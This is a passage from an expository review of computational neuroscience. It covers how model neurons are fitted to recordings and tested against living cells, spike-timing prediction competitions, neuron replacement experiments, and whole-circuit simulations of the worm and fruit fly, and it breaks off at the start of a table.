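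Gene expression can help show which currents a model should include. In a method called Patch-seq, a researcher records from a cell, sucks out its contents through the same pipette, and sequences the RNA to see which channel genes the cell uses. The RNA is a weaker guide to how much of each channel to include, because its quantity does not determine how many finished channels reach the membrane or where they end up.

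Modellers usually reduce the number of parameters they have to fit by taking some from earlier work. According to Naud and Gerstner, most competitors with detailed models took the behaviour of each channel type from published measurements and fitted only the channel densities in the cell body, which left one unknown per channel type.

### Why an average cell can be wrong

Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) showed in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* that filling in the missing densities with averages from many cells of the same type can go wrong. They first measured three potassium conductances in the same identifiable neuron from 22 crabs. The largest value of each was three to four times the smallest, although neurons of this type fire in a characteristic pattern.

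To find out what averaging does to such varied cells, they used model neurons, whose conductances they knew exactly. They gave 2,000 models random values for five conductances and picked out the 164 that fired one spike per burst. A model with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

Two of the five conductances explain the failure. A second spike needs enough sodium conductance to produce it, and enough potassium conductance to bring the voltage down after the first. Suppose, as a simplification, that a cell fires more than once per burst only if its maximum sodium conductance is above 100 and its maximum potassium conductance is above 40, in millisiemens per square centimetre. Two of the one-spike cells had these values:

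- Cell A had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20, so it had too little potassium conductance for a second spike.
- Cell B had a sodium conductance of 50 and a potassium conductance of 100, so it had too little sodium conductance.

Their two conductances average 225 and 60. Both are above the limits, so a cell with these values fires more than once. On a graph of the two conductances, the one-spike cells form an L along the axes, and the average lies between its arms.

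Small adjustments around the average would not reliably have solved the problem. Golowasch and colleagues built 500 more models with values near the average, within the normal spread of the data, and only 28 per cent fired one spike per burst. Separate graphs of each conductance showed only that low values were common. Seeing the L-shaped pattern requires measuring both conductances in the same cell, which the blocking drugs make difficult.

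Averaging often works. In the same study, it gave the right number of spikes for cells that fired two or more per burst. But a modeller can't tell in advance whether averaging will work, and nobody knows how often it fails in real neurons.

### Many solutions, but not any solution

The 164 one-spike cells show degeneracy, meaning that different combinations of parameters produce the same behaviour. In the best-known study of degeneracy in a circuit, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled the pyloric rhythm, the fast stomach rhythm of lobsters and crabs. They used three model cells, one for the pacemaker neurons and one for each of two types of follower. These neurons fire bursts in a fixed order.

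Prinz and colleagues gave each of the circuit's seven synapses five or six possible strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens, which makes 135,000 combinations. They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of one follower and six of the other, which makes 150 combinations of cells. Together these give 20,250,000 circuits, which took several months to simulate.

The cells fired in the right order in 4,047,375 of the circuits, or 20 per cent. The team then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total, all 15 were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. These circuits included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses could have any of the strengths tested. The seventh, from one follower to the other, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens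 in only 0.1 per cent of these circuits.

However, about 44 of every 45 circuits failed, even though Prinz and colleagues had chosen cells that behaved suitably on their own. A parameter can vary widely across the working circuits and still have very little room to change within any one of them.

In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020), Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues demonstrated this with a similar circuit in which all 31 conductances could vary. When they drew each conductance independently from its own range of working values, the circuit rarely produced the rhythm. When they fixed 29 conductances and varied the other two, only a narrow set of combinations worked, and increasing one often required changing the other. For example, more of the A current, a fast potassium current, required more of an inward current that activates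 when the voltage is low. In experiments, living neurons made to produce extra A channels similarly increased this inward current.

They also found a continuous path between two very different working circuits, along which the rhythm hardly changed. A small step off the path soon destroyed the rhythm.

*Models Wagging the Dog* (Nowotny and Rabinovich) questions whether a database of models can show how real circuits are built. The objection is fair for the 2004 study, because its model cells had no dendrites and the researchers chose the range of synaptic strengths. Recordings and gene expression measurements from identified crab neurons answer part of the objection, because they show two- to sixfold differences between animals in any given parameter (Marder, 2023, *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*). Real circuits therefore do vary, though less than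 the simulated ones.

### Four ways to fit a model

The oldest method is hand tuning. The modeller starts from published values, simulates the experiment, compares the model's voltage with the cell's, and changes the conductance that seems responsible for the worst mismatch. If the cell's firing slows down and the model's does not, increasing a slow potassium current may help. Hand tuning takes little computing but a lot of time and judgement, and it usually yields one set of values with no indication of how many others would have worked. Golowasch and colleagues suspect that some of this tuning corrects for the failure of averaged measurements to produce a good model, rather than for measurement errors.

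A computer can try every combination of values if there are only a few parameters. The winner of the 2009 competition described by Naud and Gerstner searched exhaustively for the best values of three parameters. But trying five values for each of the 31 conductances in the crab circuit would take about 4.7 × 10²¹ simulations.

An evolutionary search, or genetic algorithm, tries far fewer parameter sets. It starts with random sets, simulates each one, and scores how far features such as the number of spikes are from those in the recording. It keeps the best sets, combines and randomly alters them to make a new generation, and repeats. Gonçalves and colleagues tested this on a Hodgkin-Huxley model with eight unknowns, using 100 generations of 1,000 simulations. The best sets fitted well, but they came from small parts of the range that would have worked, so their similarity made the parameter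 values seem more certain than they were.

Simulation-based inference aims to find the whole range. Earlier researchers had developed the approach on small problems, and Gonçalves and colleagues extended it to detailed models of neurons and circuits. Their version has four steps:

1. The modeller chooses a plausible range for each parameter and simulates many random sets from these ranges.
2. An artificial neural network learns to estimate, from the output of a simulation, which parameters produced it. Its estimate is a probability distribution, q(θ | x), over all parameter sets θ, given the output x.
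3. The modeller gives the trained network the features of a real recording and obtains a distribution for the living cell.
4. The modeller draws parameter sets from this distribution and simulates them to check that they reproduce the recording.

Training adjusts the network to minimise −Σ log q(θ_j | x_j), where θ_j are the true parameters of simulation j, x_j is its output, and q is the probability density the network assigns to those parameters given that output. The network does best by spreading probability over all the parameter sets that could have produced the output, in proportion to how plausible each one is. If two conductances can compensate for each other, the distribution forms a ridge rather than a single peak.

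The team fitted eight recordings from mouse neurons in this way, with eight unknowns and 250,000 simulations for each cell. The recordings determined the densities of the main sodium and potassium channels fairly well, but left the leak and the slow potassium channels uncertain. The quality of the fit also depended on the choice of features. In a test on simulated data, models fitted only to the number of spikes reproduced that number but not the timing of the spikes.

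For the crab circuit, the method needed 18.5 million simulations. Fewer than 1 per cent of them produced bursts in all three cells and were usable for training. Gonçalves and colleagues consider the method challenging to apply to models with more than about 30 parameters.

Gradient descent can handle many more. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the mismatch L between model and recording, then changes all the parameters at once in the direction that reduces it:

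θ_new = θ_old − η ∂L/∂θ

Here η sets the size of the step. Calculating the derivatives is difficult because changing one parameter at a time requires a separate simulation for each. *Jaxley* (Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation program that works backwards through the equations to obtain all the derivatives together. This takes 3 to 20 times as much computation as one simulation, however many parameters there are. For a network with 3.2 million conductances, the program calculated the derivatives in 144 seconds, whereas changing one parameter at a time would have taken more than two years.

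Deistler and colleagues first used Jaxley to fit a simulated layer 5 pyramidal cell with 19 unknown parameters. Jaxley typically found a good match in nine steps and needed almost ten times fewer simulations than a genetic algorithm. Recordings from four real cells were harder to fit. Ten runs of ten steps roughly matched the firing rates but missed features such as adaptation. A thousand runs in parallel gave close matches, and a genetic algorithm on the same kind of hardware did about as well.

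Gradient descent's advantage was clearer when the team let channel densities differ between branches, which gave the model 1,390 unknowns. After 500 rounds, the genetic algorithm's error was still about 100 times larger than gradient descent's after 100 rounds. But this test also used a simulated cell, and the team gave the program the voltage in every branch. Voltage imaging might one day supply such data from a living neuron. Even with these data, some conductances could vary widely and the model would still fit, so a better search method would not have determined them.

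A model can also match a neuron's voltage closely and still contain errors. For the four real cells, Deistler and colleagues set the membrane capacitance to between 2 and 6 microfarads per square centimetre, while the usual value is about 1. Spines missing from the tracing could justify roughly doubling the capacitance, but hardly a sixfold increase. The higher values probably compensate for something else that is wrong or missing in the model.

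The team's largest example was a network with about 100,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits with 94.2 per cent accuracy. The network did not copy any living circuit, but it gives another reason to distrust typical values. Training barely changed the overall ranges of the parameters, yet resetting some groups of them to their starting values reduced accuracy, sometimes to chance.

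### Do the exact values matter?

Degeneracy may make emulation easier. If crabs with different conductances can all digest their food, a modeller may not need to copy one crab's values exactly. But parameter sets that work equally well in one condition may behave differently in another, and a modeller who has fitted only normal activity will not know which set the animal has.

Temperature is a good test because it affects every channel at once, but by different amounts. Physiologists describe the effect with Q10, the factor by which a process speeds up when the temperature rises by 10°C. Marder gives values between 1.5 and 4 for many biological processes. If the temperature rises by 16°C, a process with a Q10 of 1.5 becomes 1.9 times as fast and one with a Q10 of 4 becomes 9.2 times as fast, so currents that were in balance could easily become unbalanced.

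Tang, Goeritz and colleagues warmed the crab stomach ganglion from 7 to 23°C (*Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*). The rhythm sped up, but each neuron kept firing at nearly the same point in the cycle. Marder says that virtually all crabs of this species show this, even though their neurons have different conductances.

This supports the optimistic view for crabs, but it may not hold for models. Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, point out that random searches rarely find parameter sets that tolerate warming. Crabs have evolved combinations that do, but a model chosen only because it fits at 11°C will probably fail at warmer temperatures that the crab would tolerate.

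Above 23°C, the crabs themselves begin to differ from one another. In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) isolated the pacemaker neurons and heated them to 31°C. Some sped up, some slowed down and many stopped, apparently in two distinct ways. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* notes that researchers generally attribute such differences to the animals' different conductances. This is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody can measure all of a crab's conductances before heating it.

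The animal's history also matters. Marder compared preparations from several years and found that those from 2006 and 2016 had lost all activity by 31°C, while those from 2012 and 2021, when the sea was warmer, still had a robust rhythm. All of them had looked normal at 11°C, so recordings of normal activity at that temperature would not have shown the difference.

In models, researchers know all the conductances and can test the explanation directly. Alonso and Marder built 36 models of the crab circuit that had similar rhythms at 10°C and maintained them up to 25°C. Above that, some fell silent and others fired irregularly. The models also relied on different currents at different temperatures. In one, removing the A current badly disrupted the rhythm at 10°C but left it almost normal at 25°C. In another, removing a calcium-dependent potassium current only slowed the rhythm at 10°C but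 silenced the circuit at 25°C. For most currents, complete removal had different effects at the two temperatures in about half the models.

Exact parameter values therefore matter little under conditions like those in the fitting data, but can matter a great deal under other conditions. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that errors in synaptic strength disrupt models of this circuit less than errors in the cells' own channels, so measuring the channels accurately is more important here. Neuromodulators change this circuit's rhythm, so they provide a further test of the models.

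A neuron's conductances may also drift when it is not learning. *Gating of homeostatic regulation of intrinsic excitability produces cryptic long-term storage* describes a model neuron that adjusts its own conductances to keep its activity near a target. In one run, the activity seemed on target after five minutes, but the conductances kept drifting, and by minute 50 the neuron was firing continuously instead of in bursts.

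Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recordings of undisturbed activity are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, so modellers need to interfere with the cells when fitting a model as well as when testing it. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* also proposes fitting models of the crab circuit to its activity under a variety of conditions. To plan such experiments, a modeller can keep many parameter sets that fit the existing data and use each one to simulate possible experiments, such as warming the cell or blocking a channel. The most useful experiment is the one for which the sets give the most different predictions, because the living cell's response will then rule out the most sets.

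Several sets of parameters may still remain. For each of their 36 sets of conductances, Alonso and Marder found more than one set of temperature sensitivities that kept the rhythm going from 10 to 25°C.

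## Testing a model against the living neuron

A model with enough adjustable parameters can often match the recording used to fit it, so the standard test uses a recording the modeller hasn't seen. An experimenter injects a varying current into the cell body of a living neuron, repeats the same current several times, and records the spikes. The modeller gets the current and the cell's response for the first part of the recording, but only the current for the rest, and has to predict the missing spikes. In a 2009 competition that Gerstner and Naud describe, modellers fitted their models to 38 seconds of data and predicted the next 22 seconds. The experimenters had repeated the current 13 times in a pyramidal cell and nine times in an inhibitory neuron.

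Steps and ramps of current are useful for studying ion channels, but they are unlike the input a neuron receives in the brain. Testers therefore prefer currents that fluctuate irregularly, like the sum of many synaptic inputs. For the 2009 contest, the organisers simulated six groups of input neurons that changed their firing rates every 200 to 500 milliseconds, and injected the current those neurons would have produced.

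Most of these tests score spike times rather than the whole voltage trace. Jolivet, Schürmann and colleagues (2008), in *The quantitative single-neuron modeling competition*, explain that a spike predicted one millisecond too early or late causes a very large voltage error, even if the prediction is otherwise excellent. They had also found that the voltage between spikes was relatively easy to predict, while exact spike timing was much harder.

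### How closely a neuron repeats itself

How consistently a neuron responds to the same input limits how accurately any model can predict its response. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, measured this consistency in slices of rat cortex by injecting the same current into a neuron up to 25 times in a row.

With a constant current lasting 0.9 seconds, the time of the first spike had a standard deviation of 0.6 milliseconds across trials. Small differences in the intervals between spikes added up, and by the last spike the standard deviation was 31 milliseconds. With a fluctuating current, the timing stayed precise throughout. In the best recordings from each of ten cells, nearly all the spikes fell into clusters with a standard deviation below one millisecond. Occasionally a spike still appeared, disappeared or moved by tens of milliseconds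 from one trial to the next.

The difference depends largely on how fast the voltage is rising when it reaches the threshold. If noise shifts the voltage by 0.5 millivolts, the spike moves by about 5 milliseconds when the voltage is rising by 0.1 millivolts per millisecond, but by only 0.25 milliseconds when it is rising by 2 millivolts per millisecond. Mainen and Sejnowski found that larger fluctuations in the current made the spikes more reliable and that slower ones made them less precise. A neuron's reliability therefore depends on the current it receives, so testers have to measure it with the same current they use to test the model.

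These experiments isolated the last step in the cell's response. Mainen and Sejnowski blocked the synapses with drugs, and they point out that they did not test the reliability of synaptic transmission, which would add variability.

### Scoring the match

The competitions used a measure called the coincidence rate, Γ. A predicted spike counts as correct if it falls within a window of ±Δ around a recorded spike, and each recorded spike can be matched only once. Naud and Gerstner give the formula as:

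Γ = (N_coinc − N_chance) / [½ (1 − N_chance / N_cell) (N_cell + N_model)]

N_coinc is the number of correct predictions, and N_cell and N_model are the numbers of spikes from the cell and the model. N_chance is the number of matches expected from a model that fires at random at the same average rate. It equals 2Δ × N_cell × N_model / T, where T is the length of the recording. A perfect match gives 1, and random firing gives about 0.

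For example, suppose a cell fires 100 spikes in 20 seconds, a model fires 110, and 80 of them match to within 4 milliseconds. The number of matches expected by chance is 0.008 × 100 × 110 / 20, or 4.4. The numerator is then 75.6 and the denominator is 0.5 × 0.956 × 210, or 100.4, so Γ is 0.75. The model's extra spikes lower Γ because they raise the denominator.

The next step is to compare two recordings of the same cell. If each contains 100 spikes and 85 of them match, the same formula gives 0.84, which is the cell's intrinsic reliability. Dividing the model's score of 0.75 by 0.84 gives a scaled score of 89 per cent, which Naud and Gerstner interpret as the share of predictable spikes that the model predicted.

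Naud and Gerstner report that the width of the window has little effect on the result between about 2 and 15 milliseconds, though the exact range depends on the neuron and the experiment. A very narrow window counts ordinary jitter as error, and a very wide one lets random firing score almost as well as a good model.

Scaling biases the score towards models without noise. If a cell has 100 possible spikes and each occurs on 80 per cent of trials, two typical trials have 80 spikes each and share 64, so the cell's reliability is 0.80, ignoring chance matches. A model that always fires all 100 matches 80 of them on a typical trial and scores 80/90, or 0.89. Its scaled score is therefore 111 per cent, even though it reproduces none of the cell's variability. Later studies mostly use a related score, M_d*, which runs from 0 to 1 and corrects for this bias and for the small number of repetitions.

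Despite these faults, the coincidence rate can be more informative than the AUC. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, it revealed the effect of dendritic sodium spikes that the AUC had not shown.

### The prediction competitions

The contests, which began in 2007 at the Swiss university EPFL, let modellers compare very different models on the same data. The table gives the best scaled scores for predicting spike times, and the score of a plain leaky integrate-and-fire model where the organisers reported one.

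| Year | Cell and input | Window | Best score | Plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Pyramidal cell, fluctuating current | ±2 ms | 72% (82% for a model outside the contest) | – |
| 2008 | Pyramidal cell, fluctuating conductance | ±2 ms | 91% | 48% |
| 2009 | Pyramidal cell, fluctuating current | ±4 ms | 76% | 38% |
| 2009 | Fast-spiking inhibitory cell, fluctuating current | ±4 ms | About 100% | – |
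| 2009 | Pyramidal cell, current into cell body and dendrite | ±4 ms | 84% | – |

The 2009 winner was an integrate-and-fire model with a threshold that jumped after every spike and then decayed with time constants of 10, 50 and 200 milliseconds. The modellers took the membrane time constant from the voltage recording and fitted only the sizes of the three jumps, so the model had fewer free parameters than any other entry. Some form of adaptation made the biggest difference every year, since models with it consistently beat models without it.

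Published figures for the winning entry differ. Naud and Gerstner give 76.2 per cent for the pyramidal cell, but elsewhere in the same chapter they give 71.6 per cent for that year. In their *Science* article, Gerstner and Naud report that the winner correctly predicted 59.6 per cent of the pyramidal cell's spikes and 81.6 per cent of the inhibitory cell's. The *Science* figures are probably the scores before scaling. If so, the pyramidal cell's intrinsic reliability was 59.6/76.2, or about 0.78, and the model fell about 40 points short of perfectly matching a single trial. Another trial of the same cell would have fallen about 22 points short.

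Gerstner and Naud conclude that simple threshold models with adaptation "can predict all the predictable spikes". This is roughly true for the inhibitory cell, though the bias towards noise-free models may have improved the result. For the pyramidal cell, the models still missed about a quarter of the predictable spikes.

The 2008 test came closer to natural input because the experimenters injected conductances instead of a fixed current. They did this with a dynamic clamp, in which a computer continually measures the cell's voltage and adjusts the injected current to match what open channels would carry at that voltage:

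I = g_exc(t) (E_exc − V) + g_inh(t) (E_inh − V)

The reversal voltages were −10 millivolts for excitation and −70 for inhibition, and the conductances fluctuated around averages of 12 and 5 nanosiemens. The average conductances would inject 550 picoamperes at −60 millivolts but only 380 at −50. The test's design may partly explain the high scores. The injected conductances averaged 17 nanosiemens together, which is often more than a pyramidal cell's own conductance at rest, and the modellers knew them exactly. As Jolivet and colleagues acknowledge, the winning team also used different parameters for each test current. Someone building a copy of a cell could not do that. A similar model with one set of parameters for all the currents scored 84 per cent.

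In the test with two electrodes, the second electrode injected current into the apical dendrite, 600 to 700 micrometres from the cell body, far enough away for calcium spikes in the dendrite to interact with spikes from the cell body. A threshold model with two extra equations for the dendrite did best. *Spike-timing prediction in cortical neurons with active dendrites* (Naud, Bathellier and Gerstner, 2014) developed the idea further by treating the cell as two connected compartments.

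One challenge in 2009 used recordings from a neuron in a living animal's lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. The winning model predicted 90.5 per cent of the neuron's spikes from the spikes that arrived from the retina. This is good evidence that threshold models can work for neurons in an intact brain, but the researchers predicted this cell's response from a single input neuron, and a cortical neuron has thousands.

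The competitions provide much less evidence about detailed models with ion channels. Gerstner and Naud wrote in 2009 that nobody had submitted a prediction from one, perhaps because the parameters were too hard to tune. Naud and Gerstner's later chapter mentions a very small number of such entries, including one that missed the deadline and would have ranked third. So simple models won partly because hardly anyone entered a complex one. The result still shows that a modeller who wants only spike times can predict them well without modelling the channels.

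### Fitting many cells

Later work made the procedure fast enough to use on large numbers of neurons. In *Automated High-Throughput Characterization of Single Neurons by Means of Simplified Spiking Models* (2015), Pozzorini, Mensi and colleagues designed a test that takes about five minutes per cell. The experimenter injects a fluctuating current for 100 seconds to fit the model, then injects a new 10-second current nine times, with rests in between. A computer fits the model while the recording continues.

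Their model is an integrate-and-fire neuron that adapts in two ways. Each spike triggers a current and also moves the firing threshold. The model fires at random, with a probability that rises steeply as the voltage approaches the threshold. The modeller estimates the size and time course of both kinds of adaptation from the recordings instead of assuming them. In ten pyramidal cells from layer 5 of the mouse cortex, the model's average M_d* score was 0.79 at ±4 milliseconds. It also explained 80 per cent of the variance in the voltage between spikes. Extending the fitting data from 100 to 120 seconds did not improve the spike predictions, so the remaining errors probably came from the form of the model rather than a shortage of data.

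The Allen Institute has fitted models to far more cells. *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types* (Teeter, Iyer and colleagues, 2018) describes point-neuron models of 645 cells from 16 lines of genetically modified mice. The researchers added in stages features such as adaptation, and the more complex versions were better at predicting responses to new stimuli. *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types* (Gouwens, Berg and colleagues, 2018) describes models of 170 neurons that include ion channels and traced cell shapes. The researchers also tested these models on new stimuli, and found that they preserved the differences between groups of cells.

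Researchers in these projects can fit each cell's parameters automatically, which largely resolves the concern that neurons are too individual to model. The resulting model is a good copy of the cell only if it also responds as the cell does to input unlike the current used for fitting.

### When a good score does not carry over

Mensi, Hagens and colleagues (2016), in *Enhanced Sensitivity to Rapid Input Fluctuations by Nonlinear Threshold Dynamics*, tested this directly in six pyramidal cells from mice. They used the same type of model as Pozzorini and colleagues. It predicted 76 per cent of the spikes when fitted to a current with the same statistics as the test current, but only 49 per cent in the same test when fitted to currents that varied widely in their average strength and in the size of their fluctuations.

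More varied data made the model worse because no single set of parameters could describe the cell across the whole range of inputs. With weak input, the cells responded to roughly the last 27 milliseconds of current, but with strong input, they responded to only about the last 5. The model couldn't reproduce this change because its membrane time constant was fixed.

Mensi and colleagues found that the threshold was responsible for much of the change. When the voltage stays high for a while, some sodium channels inactivate, and the cell then needs a higher voltage to fire. They added an equation for a threshold θ that follows the membrane potential V:

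τ_θ dθ/dt = −θ + θ₀ + θ_∞(V)

Here θ₀ is the baseline threshold, and θ_∞(V) is close to zero at low voltages but rises by about one millivolt for each millivolt of V at high ones. The time constant τ_θ averaged 8.6 milliseconds. A slow rise in voltage therefore also raises the threshold and may never trigger a spike. During a rise that takes only one millisecond, the threshold completes at most about 11 per cent of its adjustment, so the cell fires. With this addition, the model predicted 83 per cent of the spikes after fitting to similar currents and 75 per cent after fitting to the varied collection.

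The first model's failure also shows how a modeller can mistake a model's error for noise in the neuron. A model with random firing has a parameter for the amount of randomness, and fitting raises it to account for anything the model cannot explain. After fitting to the varied currents, this parameter was 2.7 millivolts in the first model and 0.6 in the improved one, although both described the same cells, so the first model had made the cells seem much noisier than they were. Repeating the same current, as Mainen and Sejnowski did, lets researchers estimate a neuron's noise without a model.

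A model that works for one type of neuron can fail for another. In *Temporal derivative computation in the dorsal raphe network*, Harkin, Lynn and colleagues (2023) fitted the model used by Pozzorini and colleagues to several types of mouse neuron. It scored 0.78 for pyramidal cells in the prefrontal cortex, but only 0.35 for neurons that release serotonin in the dorsal raphe, a region of the brainstem. The serotonin neurons have a strong A-type potassium current, which delays their spikes. When the researchers measured this current and added it to the model, the score rose to 0.48. A more flexible model with a voltage-dependent threshold reached 0.54, which was not significantly better.

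Harkin and colleagues conclude from this that adding more channels would be unlikely to improve the predictions. That may be too strong, because the comparison covers only the effects that the flexible model could represent, and something must account for the gap between 0.54 and 1. But their work does show a practical way to improve a simple model by finding the cells it predicts badly, measuring the missing current and adding it.

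### What current injection cannot test

Current injected at the cell body bypasses the dendrites. Pozzorini and colleagues tested their point neuron on Hay's compartmental model of a layer 5 cell as well as on living cells. They injected current only at the cell body of Hay's model and added noise to make its responses vary. The point neuron scored 0.80, almost the same as for living cells. This unintentionally showed that a model with no dendrites can do well in this test even when the cell it imitates certainly has active ones. To test the dendrites, experimenters need to stimulate many points on them, as glutamate uncaging allows.

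Most of the recordings also come from brain slices in a salt solution, without the neuromodulators that would reach the cell in a living animal. Harkin and colleagues found that the rise in threshold after each spike was smaller near body temperature than in their main experiments, so parameters from a cool slice may not suit a neuron at body temperature. Age may also matter, because the mice that Pozzorini and colleagues used were only 13 to 15 days old.

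Finally, the recordings are short. Mainen and Sejnowski kept each set of trials under two minutes to avoid drift, and Pozzorini and colleagues rejected cells whose resting voltage moved by 2.5 millivolts or more during the experiment. These limits make sense for testing a fixed model, but they mean that the scores come from unusually stable cells and don't measure how well a model would follow a neuron that is learning.

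### Putting a model in a neuron's place

Researchers can connect an artificial neuron to living ones and see whether they work together, instead of comparing two lists of spike times. The full test is to replace one particular neuron in its circuit with a model, and several experiments have done parts of this.

The dynamic clamp makes such connections possible. Andrew Sharp, Eve Marder and colleagues described it in 1993 as a way to add artificial channels and synapses to living neurons. A computer that also simulates a whole neuron can inject that neuron's synaptic currents into a living cell and feed the cell's voltage back into the simulation.

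In 2000 Attila Szücs, Allen Selverston and colleagues built an electronic neuron that fired in bursts like those in the lobster's stomach circuit. They connected it in both directions to living neurons whose rhythm was impaired because the researchers had isolated them from the rest of the circuit, and the normal rhythm returned. This is evidence that an artificial neuron can replace a living one in a circuit, but the test was easy to pass. The rhythm returned whether the electronic neuron's own bursts were regular or irregular, so quite different replacements could evidently restore it. The electronic neuron also imitated the cells' general behaviour without copying their ion channels.

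Gwendal Le Masson and colleagues used a similar method in 2002 to study the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. They connected living relay neurons in a slice to artificial inhibitory neurons and supplied simulated input from the eye. By changing the strength of the artificial inhibition, they could control how faithfully the relay neurons passed on the signal. The artificial cells replaced one type of neuron in a small loop, but the team did not fit them to particular neurons they had removed.

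Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal solid state neurons*, came closer to copying the cell. They estimated the parameters of individual ion channels from recordings of rat neurons in the hippocampus and in the circuits that control breathing, then built the resulting equations into analogue electronic chips. The chips responded to a wide range of injected currents almost exactly as the living neurons had. They reproduce separate ionic currents, so they are emulations at that level. But they were tested against recordings, not in place of a neuron in a working circuit, and they had no dendrites with thousands of synapses.

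The best-known work in people is the memory prosthesis that Robert Hampson and colleagues tested in 2018. The participants had epilepsy and already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate their seizures. They had to remember an image briefly and then pick it out from several others. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the firing of neurons in CA1, one part of the hippocampus, from the firing of neurons in CA3, which sends signals to CA1. They then stimulated CA1 with patterns derived from the model while the participants looked at new images. Short-term memory improved by 37 per cent, and later recognition of the images by 35 per cent.

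The participants' own neurons were still connected and active, and the device's stimulation added to what they were doing. It didn't replace any neurons, although people sometimes call it an artificial hippocampus. An earlier rat experiment, by Theodore Berger, Hampson and colleagues in 2011, was closer to a replacement. They used a drug to disrupt transmission in the hippocampus, which impaired the rats' memory, and stimulation based on the same kind of model restored their performance. But each electrode stimulated many cells at once, and the model didn't include membranes or channels. This work is strong evidence that a simulation of the signals between two groups of neurons can be accurate enough to be useful, but it doesn't test whether anyone can copy the neurons themselves.

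## Connecting model neurons into circuits and nervous systems

Some researchers replace a single neuron in a living circuit with a model, while others model the whole circuit by wiring thousands of model neurons together as in a real animal. They can't fit each model neuron to its own cell, because nobody has made the necessary recordings from every neuron in any brain. Most therefore use very simple model neurons and rely on the wiring diagram. These networks can predict some of an animal's responses surprisingly well, even though their neurons are not accurate copies.

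### The worm

John White and colleagues published the wiring diagram of *C. elegans* in 1986, after about 15 years of tracing neurons through electron micrographs by hand. It contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the diagram combines sections from five worms, including a larva and a male, so it doesn't describe any one animal exactly.

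Modellers soon tried to turn the diagram into a working simulation. According to the magazine Asterisk, a team at Hiroshima University described a simulation of the worm's movement circuits in 2004 that responded to simulated touches on the head. The team didn't know the electrical properties of the neurons or of their connections, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right response.

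OpenWorm, which Giovanni Idili and Stephen Larson started in 2011, aimed to simulate an entire worm. One of its programs simulates the neurons, either as integrate-and-fire units or as compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley channels, and another simulates the body. The virtual worm can crawl, and the project compares its movements with those of real worms. But in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so what the body touches cannot affect the neurons.

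The larger problem was missing parameters, because the diagram shows which cells connect but not how strong the synapses are or which channels each neuron has. Patch-clamp recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm borrowed values from related channels in other animals. Making more recordings was slow because an experimenter has to cut through the tough outer layer of an immobilised worm, and Asterisk puts the practical limit at about three neurons at once.

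Most worm neurons probably send graded signals rather than spikes, releasing more transmitter as their voltage rises. A plain integrate-and-fire neuron would therefore be the wrong model for most of them, even if its parameters were perfect.

David Dalrymple began a separate project, Nemaload, to measure the missing properties by stimulating living worms' neurons with light many thousands of times. In 2011 Dalrymple predicted that the problem would be solved by 2020, but the project ended in 2012. The tools for stimulating and recording many neurons together were not ready, and experiments such as the signal atlas by Randi and colleagues came a decade later.

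BAAIWorm, a more recent model published by Mengdi Zhao and colleagues in 2024, connects the neurons and the body in both directions. Its 136 neurons have compartments and ion channels, and the body's movement through a simulated fluid changes what the sensory neurons detect. The team fitted the cell models to recordings from a few types of neuron, then adjusted the connection strengths until the correlations between neurons resembled those in calcium recordings. The virtual worm zigzags towards food, as real worms do. This is progress, but different parameter values can produce similar activity (degeneracy), so the match doesn't show that the model's parameters are the same as the worm's.

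Other researchers have left out the biology and trained artificial neural networks on recorded activity. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a project by Simeon and colleagues that used calcium recordings from 284 worms, with the first half of each recording for training and the second half for testing. The best networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. These networks are simulations in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, and they don't include the worm's senses or behaviour.

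### A fly brain made of identical neurons

The wiring diagram of the adult fruit fly's brain, called FlyWire, gave modellers a much larger network to work with. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned it into a working model with 127,400 neurons. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with the same parameters. It rests at −52 millivolts, fires at −45, and follows two equations:

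T dv/dt = g − (v − v_rest),  τ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the membrane potential, g is the synaptic input in millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, g jumps 1.8 milliseconds later in each neuron it contacts. The size of the jump is W times the number of synapses between the two neurons, and the jump is positive if the sending neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory.

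W, the strength of one synapse, is 0.275 millivolts throughout the brain. Since g fades quickly, a spike that arrives through one synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts. A single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire.

The synapse counts came from electron microscope images, and a program had predicted each neuron's transmitter from the same images. Shiu and colleagues assumed that GABA and glutamate always inhibit and that all other transmitters, including dopamine, excite. They took the electrical constants from earlier fly studies and fitted only W. They chose W so that a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. MN9 helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube). No neuron in the model fires until the modeller stimulates one.

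The team then activated or silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on flies. These are some of the tests:

| Question | Experimental evidence | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
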